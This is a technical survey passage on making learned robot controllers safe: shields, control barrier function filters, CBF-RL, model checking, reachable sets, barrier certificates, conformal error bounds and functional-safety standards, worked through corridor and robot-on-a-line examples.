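Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges in finite environments and conclude that the final policy never violates its constraint if that is possible. The conclusion holds when each action has a single outcome, but not in general, because the safety value is an average over outcomes. If the robustness is 1 in cells 0 to 4 of the corridor and −1 in the work area, moving right from cell 3 has a safety value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is well above the limit of 0, despite a 10% chance of a violation.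 With this scoring, the method would allow any risk below 50%.

The experiments used three simulated robots, with five training runs for each task. The forbidden regions existed only in the specification, so robots could pass through them. In the tasks with safety constraints, the success rates were:

| Task | Point robot | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot | Best baseline on any robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
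| Reach a goal, avoid a region | 100% | 95% | 85% | 15% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| Patrol two goals, avoid a region | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 0% |

The 60% is an average over five training runs. Given the reported standard deviation, three runs must have produced policies that always succeeded and the other two policies that always failed.

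One baseline, CRM with reward shaping, also failed most tasks when there were no constraints, so its results are weak evidence about safety. The other, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate policy for each goal and penalizes each unsafe step by 1,000. It succeeded in 76% to 100% of runs without constraints but in at most 15% with them, which is better evidence that a large penalty is not enough.

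When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the minimum in ACQL's safety value with the usual discounted sum of costs, success on constrained tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The main results imply a starting figure of 87.5% rather than 75.4%, but the drop is large either way. The success rates do not separate unsafe runs from unfinished ones.

The team also trained a policy to move a robot arm to three points in a cabinet without hitting the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and the team then used it on a physical UR5e arm in a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly. Because ACQL learns from violations, it should also be trained in a simulator.

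### Filtering continuous commands

A shield in the original form chooses from a finite list of actions, but many robots take continuous commands, such as speeds. A control barrier function h can limit these commands. It is at least zero in safe positions and negative in unsafe ones, and the filter allows a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h.

The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. (A barrier certificate uses a similar function to prove that a finished controller is safe.)

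In the continuous corridor, where the work area begins at x = 5 metres, the barrier function is h = 5 − x. With α = 1 per second, the robot may move right at up to 5 − x metres per second, which is 1 m/s at the shelf and 0.1 m/s at x = 4.9. If the policy outputs 1.5 m/s at the shelf, the filter reduces the command to 1 m/s, the smallest change that satisfies the limit. For a single barrier, a short formula gives the corrected command. With several barriers, the filter usually has to solve a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step.

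The filter needs a model of how commands affect the robot. The calculation above assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can brake at only 0.4 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s at the shelf needs 1.25 metres to stop and ends up 0.25 metres inside the work area. The engineer can prevent this by including the stopping distance in the barrier,

h = 5 − x − v² / 0.8,

for a robot moving right at speed v. At the shelf, this h is already negative at 1 m/s, so the robot has to slow down earlier.

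### Training with a filter and removing it

A robot trained without a filter may propose unsafe commands constantly, and a filter added later may make it overly cautious. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the filter during training and also penalise the policy whenever the filter has to intervene. The penalty has two parts, one for how far the command breaks the barrier condition and one for how much the filter changes it. In their navigation task, it is proportional to

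min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1,

where v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the corrected one, a is the gradient of h, and b = −αh. For the 1.5 m/s command at the shelf, with σ = 0.5, the two parts are −0.5 and −0.63.

The simulator moves in small time steps, while the barrier condition assumes continuous time. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, h can fall below its usual lower bound only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. A robot close to the boundary could therefore cross it slightly.

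They compared four ways of training a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles. Success rates in 1,000 random test environments were:

| Training | With filter in operation | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without any protection. Adding the penalty fixed most of this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

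The results also leave some doubt about how much the training filter helps after it is removed. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be due to chance. When the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the difference was clearer (91.7% against 87.6%).

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and tested it without a run-time filter. It located obstacles with a camera and steered around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without barriers stumbled, and it also climbed several outdoor staircases.

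The hardware tests ran without the filter because noisy position estimates make it hard to use on a real robot. The same noise can also mislead the policy, and nothing checks the policy's commands. The paper describes individual runs but gives no success rate, so the tests show that the robot can avoid obstacles without a filter, but not how often it fails.

### Barriers that change with the task state

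CBF-RL uses the same safety rule throughout a task. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, Li and Belta (2019) build the barriers from the automaton, so the barriers can change as the task progresses. In each task state, a program negates the conditions for entering a trap state and turns the results into barriers.

Suppose the bench in the corridor covers positions up to x = 0.5 and the robot must not go there before visiting the shelf. Until the robot reaches the shelf, the filter uses two barriers, x − 0.5 and 5 − x, so at x = 1 the robot may move left at no more than 0.5 m/s. When the robot reaches the shelf, the automaton changes state and the filter drops the first barrier, so the robot can drive to the bench at any speed.

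The same quadratic program can also steer the robot toward its current goal. If this conflicts with a barrier, the barrier takes priority. Li and Belta use the filter during and after learning, and tested the system in simulation. The filter requires the robot's equations of motion, but other parts of the environment can be unknown.

Barriers that cover only the current task state can fail to prevent a violation when that state changes. Suppose a new rule forbids a loaded robot from going beyond x = 3.5. The robot collects its part at x = 4, so it breaks the rule as soon as it is loaded, before the filter can make it move back at 0.5 m/s or faster. A shield computed over product states would have kept the robot from going to the shelf, which would have alerted the engineer to the conflict between the rule and the task. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications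 with Bounded Controls* (2026) combines the two approaches by using barrier-like functions to approximate the winning set of an LTL formula for robots with limited commands.

Corrections can also teach the robot to avoid violating the rule without first violating it. In *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), the learner receives a penalty proportional to each correction, and the automaton moves to an unsafe state as if the violation had occurred.

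### Models, fallbacks and wrong labels

The methods differ in when they protect people and in what the robot does when it has no safe option:

| Method | During training | In operation | Model | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | Prevents violations | Prevents violations | All possible outcomes | Cannot happen in the winning region |
| Probabilistic shield | Limits risk | Limits risk | Outcome probabilities | Takes the safest action |
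| ACQL | No protection | Learned estimate | None | Selection rule has no answer |
| Li and Belta's filter | Prevents violations | Prevents violations | Equations of motion | Quadratic program has no solution |
| CBF-RL | Filters commands in simulation | Learned behaviour only | Simplified equations of motion | Policy acts unchecked |

An engineer has to add a fallback to the two methods that don't specify one. An ACQL robot could take the action with the highest safety value, and a robot with a barrier filter could brake as hard as possible, but neither fallback is necessarily safe.

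All these protections also depend on correct information about the robot's surroundings. If the robot is in cell 3 but its sensors report cell 2, even an absolute shield lets it move right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) works with noisy sensor readings and makes the policy safer without sorting actions strictly into safe and unsafe.

Wrong labels can do more damage when constraints change with the task state. A false "at the shelf" label removes the barrier around the bench, and the robot can drive there empty-handed. If the detector misses the shelf, the barrier stays and the robot cannot deliver its part. An engineer can enforce the rule about people, G ¬h, in every task state so that no label can switch it off.

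## Proving that a learned controller meets its specification

A shield or a barrier filter corrects a controller while the robot is moving. Verification happens earlier. An engineer freezes the trained controller and tries to show, before anyone switches the robot on, that it will meet its specification. The full claim is:

For every starting state in I and every disturbance in D, running the controller π in the model M produces a trace that satisfies φ.

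The engineer chooses I, D, M and φ, and whether the claim holds depends on all four. In the corridor, a policy that drives right to the shelf and then left to the bench never enters the work area if the robot starts in cell 2 and always moves exactly one cell. If D includes overshooting by one cell, the same policy can enter the work area, so the claim is false.

Four kinds of evidence bear on such a claim:

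- A proof covers every run that the model allows.
- A statistical bound covers a stated share of runs, such as 95%, under the conditions that produced the data.
- Run-time monitoring covers only the run in progress.
- Falsification is a search for a run that breaks the formula. One such run disproves the claim, but an unsuccessful search proves nothing.

Manganaris and colleagues group the routes to a proof by the formulas they support. Routes that support more formulas tend to scale worse:

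| Route | Inputs besides the controller | Output | Formulas | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Finite map of states and moves, automaton | Yes, or a run that breaks the formula | Any LTL formula | Poor |
| Reachable sets | Equations of motion, starting states | Sets that contain every possible run | Mostly "reach A and avoid B" | Moderate |
| Certificates | Candidate function, equations of motion for a full proof | Proof for all future time | Stay in a safe set, or settle in a goal region | Good |

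### Checking every run on a finite map

Synthesis searches the product of a robot's map and an automaton for a run that satisfies the formula. Model checking uses the same kind of product, but the controller is already fixed and the automaton accepts the runs that violate the formula. If the model checker finds no accepted run, the controller satisfies the formula in this model.

Suppose the corridor robot can overshoot by one cell. For the rule G ¬h, the program returns the run 2, 3, 5, in which the robot overshoots the shelf. For the delivery half of the task, a counterexample has to be an endless run. If a badly trained policy goes right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, the program returns the loop 2, 3, 2, 3, and so on. Both runs show the engineer where the policy goes wrong.

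The corridor has only 24 product states. A robot with continuous movements needs a much larger map, because the engineer must divide every state variable into intervals. With 100 intervals each, one position and one speed give 10,000 cells. An arm with six joints has twelve such variables and therefore 10²⁴ cells, multiplied again by the number of automaton states. The map must also include every move the robot could make from any point in a cell. Manganaris and colleagues cite work from 2019 that verified a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller and lidar in this way, but that work assumed linear dynamics and one type of network. They regard a faithful finite map as unrealistic in most cases.

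A program can avoid listing all the cells by describing them with formulas and limiting the number of steps. For k steps, it asks an SMT solver to satisfy

Start(s₀) ∧ Allowed(e) ∧ Step(e, s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(e, sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(e, s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(e, sₖ)),

where e describes the surroundings and s₀ to sₖ are the robot's states. In 2026, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, used an SMT query to check missions by a single drone. The drone follows a fixed mission policy, and the solver is free to choose the surroundings within stated limits, including the obstacles, the no-fly zones and the altitude limits. The model also contains the drone's stepwise movement in three dimensions, its battery level and an emergency state for situations from which it can no longer recover safely.

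If the solver finds a solution, it returns a layout and a flight that violates the mission requirements. If there is no solution, no layout within the limits can cause a violation. Random testing can't guarantee this. If one layout in 10,000 leads the drone into a no-fly zone, a thousand random tests would miss it about 90% of the time, but the solver would find it.

However, a proof for up to three obstacles and 50 steps doesn't cover a fourth obstacle or a battery that runs out at step 51. The drone in Ul Ain and colleagues' work is also abstract, so the proof covers the mission's logic but not errors in a camera or flight controller.

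### Reachable sets for a neural controller

Reachability analysis follows a set of states at once. Starting from the set of initial states I, a program computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe for that many steps. If one of them does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones.

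A small example shows how quickly they can grow. A robot on a line has position x and moves to x′ = x + u at each step. Its controller outputs u = −0.5 times the measured position. The robot starts somewhere with |x| ≤ 1, and positions with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe. With exact measurements, x′ = 0.5x, so the robot's distance from zero halves at every step. But suppose the program passes only the range of possible commands from the controller to the model of the robot. It then has to allow for a robot at x = 1 that receives the command meant for x = −1:

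| Step | True range of positions | Computed from separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |

After two steps the computed range includes unsafe positions that the robot can never reach. Early tools for neural controllers enclosed the network's outputs in boxes, and their errors also grew rapidly. Later tools, including Sherlock and newer versions of Verisig, use Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. In the example, the polynomial would be −0.5x, so the program can add it to x and get 0.5x.

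Most of these methods handle only reach-avoid tasks. In 2023, Hashemi and others built a network to verify more general STL formulas. It maps each starting state to the robustness of the resulting run. They then checked whether any starting state gives a negative robustness value. Manganaris and colleagues note that set-based methods need accurate, deterministic models and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

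Verification can take days even when the system has only two state variables. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) analysed Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The state is the car's position and speed. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and a second network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 image. Computing the reachable sets for 90 steps took between 48 and 283 hours, depending on how the program represented the camera errors.

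To get tighter sets, Geng and colleagues divided the range of starting positions, from −0.55 to −0.45, into 200 pieces and verified them in parallel. The paper gives the width of each piece as 0.0001, but 200 pieces of that width would cover only a fifth of the range. This is probably a misprint, but it matters because the proof is supposed to cover every starting position.

### A barrier certificate step by step

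A barrier certificate proves safety without following the robot step by step. It is a function B that separates the states the robot can reach from the unsafe ones. For the robot on a line, B(x) = x² − 1 works because it meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting position. If |x| ≤ 1, then x² ≤ 1.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe position. If |x| ≥ 2, then B(x) ≥ 3.
- No step leads from B(x) ≤ 0 to B(x′) > 0. With exact measurements, B(x′) = 0.25x² − 1, which is at most −0.75 when |x| ≤ 1.

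The robot starts with B ≤ 0 and every step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe position, however long it runs.

Now suppose that each measurement has an error e. The controller receives x + e, and the next position is

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

If |x| ≤ 1 and the error is at most ε, then |x′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5ε. This bound is at most 1 exactly when ε ≤ 1, so the proof holds for errors of up to 1.

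This certificate fails when ε = 1.2. A robot at x = 1 might measure −0.2 and move right to 1.1, where B = 0.21 > 0. The robot is still safe, however, and the certificate B(x) = x² − 1.44 proves it. Its safe set is |x| ≤ 1.2, and from any point in that set the next position is at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2 from zero. The same argument works with x² − ε² whenever 1 ≤ ε < 2.

With ε = 2.5, no certificate can exist. If every measurement is 2.5 too low, the robot goes from 1 to 1.75 and then to 2.125, which is unsafe. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the robot is unsafe or that the proof needs a better certificate.

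For complicated robots, a neural network can represent B. Training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states, but B may still violate them between the samples. Some methods therefore use an SMT solver to search for a state where a condition fails, add any such state to the training data and repeat. Given B(x) = x² − 1 and errors of up to 1.2, the solver could return x = 1 and e = −1.2, and the learner could respond by widening the safe set. To check every state, the solver needs equations for the robot's movement, whereas training can use recorded runs instead. The advantage that Manganaris and colleagues attribute to certificates, that they don't require an explicit model of the robot, therefore applies to such training but not to the solver's check.

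Engineers use barrier certificates to prove rules of the form "always stay safe" and Lyapunov functions to prove rules of the form "eventually reach the goal and stay there". A Lyapunov function decreases along every run until the robot reaches the goal. Tumova and colleagues describe barriers that change over time and can enforce some STL deadlines, though formulas with "or" are difficult because they create points where the barrier has no derivative.

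### When a network measures the position

The certificate for the robot on a line holds for any sensor whose error never exceeds 1. If the sensor is a neural network that reads the position from a camera image, someone has to show that its error stays within that limit. A small average error is not enough, because a network that is off by 0.1 on most images, but by 2.5 on two consecutive images because of glare, can still drive the robot into the unsafe region.

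One option is to prove bounds on the controller's output for every image in a defined family. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into its objects, calculates how each object's pixels can change as it moves, and combines the results into lower and upper bounds for every pixel in the image. A verifier can then bound the network's output and compute reachable sets. The method has worked on three standard control simulations, CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot. The proof covers only images that the geometric model can produce, so the model would have to include dirt on the lens for the proof to cover it.

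The other option is conformal prediction, which derives a statistical limit from recorded runs. An engineer records N runs, notes the largest measurement error in each, and sorts these values. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any of the N + 1 possible ranks. The value at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

is therefore a limit that the new run respects with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, it is the 1,426th smallest value. If this value is at most 1, the certificate x² − 1 keeps the robot on a line safe throughout a run of the same length with probability at least 95%.

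The guarantee does not cover the remaining 5% of runs, although a large error does not necessarily cause an accident. If the error exceeds the limit in exactly 5% of independent runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 runs is 64%.

Geng and colleagues used the fact that a camera's errors depend on where the car is. They divided the track into regions and computed a separate limit for each one, sharing the permitted 5% among them. With seven regions and equal shares, each gets about 0.7%, and its limit is the tenth-largest of 1,500 recorded values if every run passes through the region. The probability that any of the limits fails is at most the sum of the shares, so the whole run still has a 95% guarantee. They compared this with an existing method that sets a limit for each time step:

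| Error limits | Total width of the reachable sets | Computing time | Test runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| Two regions | 9.85 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| Time steps, best of four versions | 5.51 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Using more regions gave tighter reachable sets but usually took longer. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the program has to track two versions of it with different error limits, and each version can split again. Geng and colleagues also developed a way to merge similar versions, though merging makes the sets larger. In Mountain Car, there were never enough versions to trigger merging.

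The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are correct and the starting positions and camera errors follow the same distribution as in the recorded runs. The controller must also stay the same, because a different one would take the car to different places and produce different images. Geng and colleagues trained the camera network on clear images, then blurred the images in the recorded runs to imitate a change in conditions. The limits account for the blur because the recordings contain it, but they would not account for fog that appears after the recordings end.

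### Bounds for labels and learned task states

Labels are discrete, so an engineer can't treat a wrong one as a small measurement error. If a detector falsely reports the shelf, the automaton moves to *collected*, and any proof that relied on the true task state no longer applies. The engineer can instead bound the probability that a run contains a wrong label. If all the labels in a run are correct with probability at least 0.97, and the position error stays within its limit with probability at least 0.95, then both hold with probability at least 0.92, even if the failures are related.

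Conformal methods can also output a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a stated probability. The robot then takes only actions that are safe for every label in the set. It becomes more cautious as its detector becomes less certain, and it may stop altogether if the set often includes "person nearby". *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines conformal prediction with shields.

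Learned embeddings also need an error bound. A proof that a controller keeps an embedding inside some region protects people in a corridor only if the engineer can also bound the error in converting embeddings to positions in metres. The lemma behind Actor-Predictor has a similar gap, because it depends on a prediction error that the experiments did not measure.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

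Some monitors use a model of the robot to forecast the next few seconds, so they can raise an alarm before a violation. Others look for signs of trouble, such as camera images unlike those in training, without checking a formula. Manganaris and colleagues report that the second kind of monitor has worked on real robots with one and two arms. They call for similar progress with monitors that check precise specifications.

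A monitor can also check whether a proof still applies. The robot on a line needs its camera error to stay below 1. Suppose it has a second sensor that is always accurate to within 0.1. If the two readings differ by less than 0.9, the camera error is below 1, and the certificate holds. If they differ by more than 1.1, the error is above 1. Between these values, the error could be above or below 1, so a cautious engineer would have the robot stop whenever the difference reaches 0.9. This rule also works in fog, provided that fog affects only the camera.

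The robot still needs a safe way to stop. Braking may be enough for a wheeled robot in a corridor, but a drone falls if it switches off its motors.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification needs fewer assumptions than a proof because it only has to run the system. A typical program picks a starting state and a series of disturbances, measures the robustness of the resulting run, and changes its choices to lower it. If the robustness falls below zero, the program has found a violation.

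If the robot on a line starts at x = 1 and each error is equally likely to have any value from −2.5 to 2.5, only about one pair of errors in 400 takes it to an unsafe position within two steps. A search guided by robustness can detect that lower readings bring the robot closer to 2 and keep lowering them, rather than relying on chance to produce such a pair.

Cameras make the search harder because there are so many possible images. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method for self-driving systems that splits the search in two. One part looks for perception errors that would make the controller violate its specification. The other looks for images that cause the perception network to make such errors, and each part narrows the other. Most perception errors are harmless at most moments, so the method can concentrate on those that would lead to a violation.

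An engineer can use falsification before attempting a proof. A few minutes of searching for a violation may reveal a faulty controller and avoid days of reachability analysis.

### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof about a wrong formula can give false confidence. If an engineer writes ¬G h instead of G ¬h, a model checker will approve a robot that drives into the work area. A proof can also mislead when the formula includes assumptions. In the LTL fragment GR(1), a specification has the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the robot does its task". If someone violates the assumption, the formula is true whatever the robot does. A robot can therefore satisfy "if nobody stands at the shelf, never hit anyone" and still hit a person who steps up to the shelf.

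*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) offers statistical guarantees for translating instructions from ordinary language into LTL. This helps with mistakes in translation, but it can't add a rule that the person forgot to mention.

A wrong model undermines a proof just as easily. The certificate is correct for a level floor, but suppose the floor slopes and the robot on a line rolls an extra 1.2 to the right at every step. Even with perfect measurements, it goes from 1 to 1.7 and then to 2.05.

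Tumova and colleagues make this dependence explicit for an underwater robot in currents that can't be predicted precisely. Their program searches for the largest disturbances under which the robot can still satisfy its STL formula, instead of assuming a limit on the current. The operator can then compare the result with the conditions at sea and decide whether to launch. For the robot on a line, any extra movement of less than 1 per step is safe if the measurements are exact.

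The third gap is a hazard that no proposition represents. The corridor formula refers to the shelf, the bench and the work area, but it has no symbol for a part that falls on someone's foot or a visitor standing in cell 3. A program can prove that every possible run satisfies the formula even if every run includes one of these hazards.

### How functional-safety standards differ

ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, requires designers to identify hazards and assess their risks before choosing protective measures. A person identifying hazards may notice the visitor in cell 3, which a verification program can't do.

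ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, such as an emergency stop, and grades them from performance level a to level e. Level d, which the 2011 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 required by default, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. That rate covers random hardware faults; for software, ISO 13849-1 instead sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and test it.

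Statistical guarantees for a neural network that processes camera images are hard to extend to very low failure rates. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 recorded runs to limit failures to 5% of runs, and at least 999,999 to limit them to one in a million. If each run lasted an hour, recording the larger set would take 114 years of continuous driving, and the conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

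An engineer can avoid this by keeping the safety function separate from the learned controller. In the corridor, a switch at the edge of cell 5 could cut power to the motors, with enough space beyond it for the robot to stop. The switch, the power circuit and the brakes would then have to meet the required performance level, but the camera network would not.
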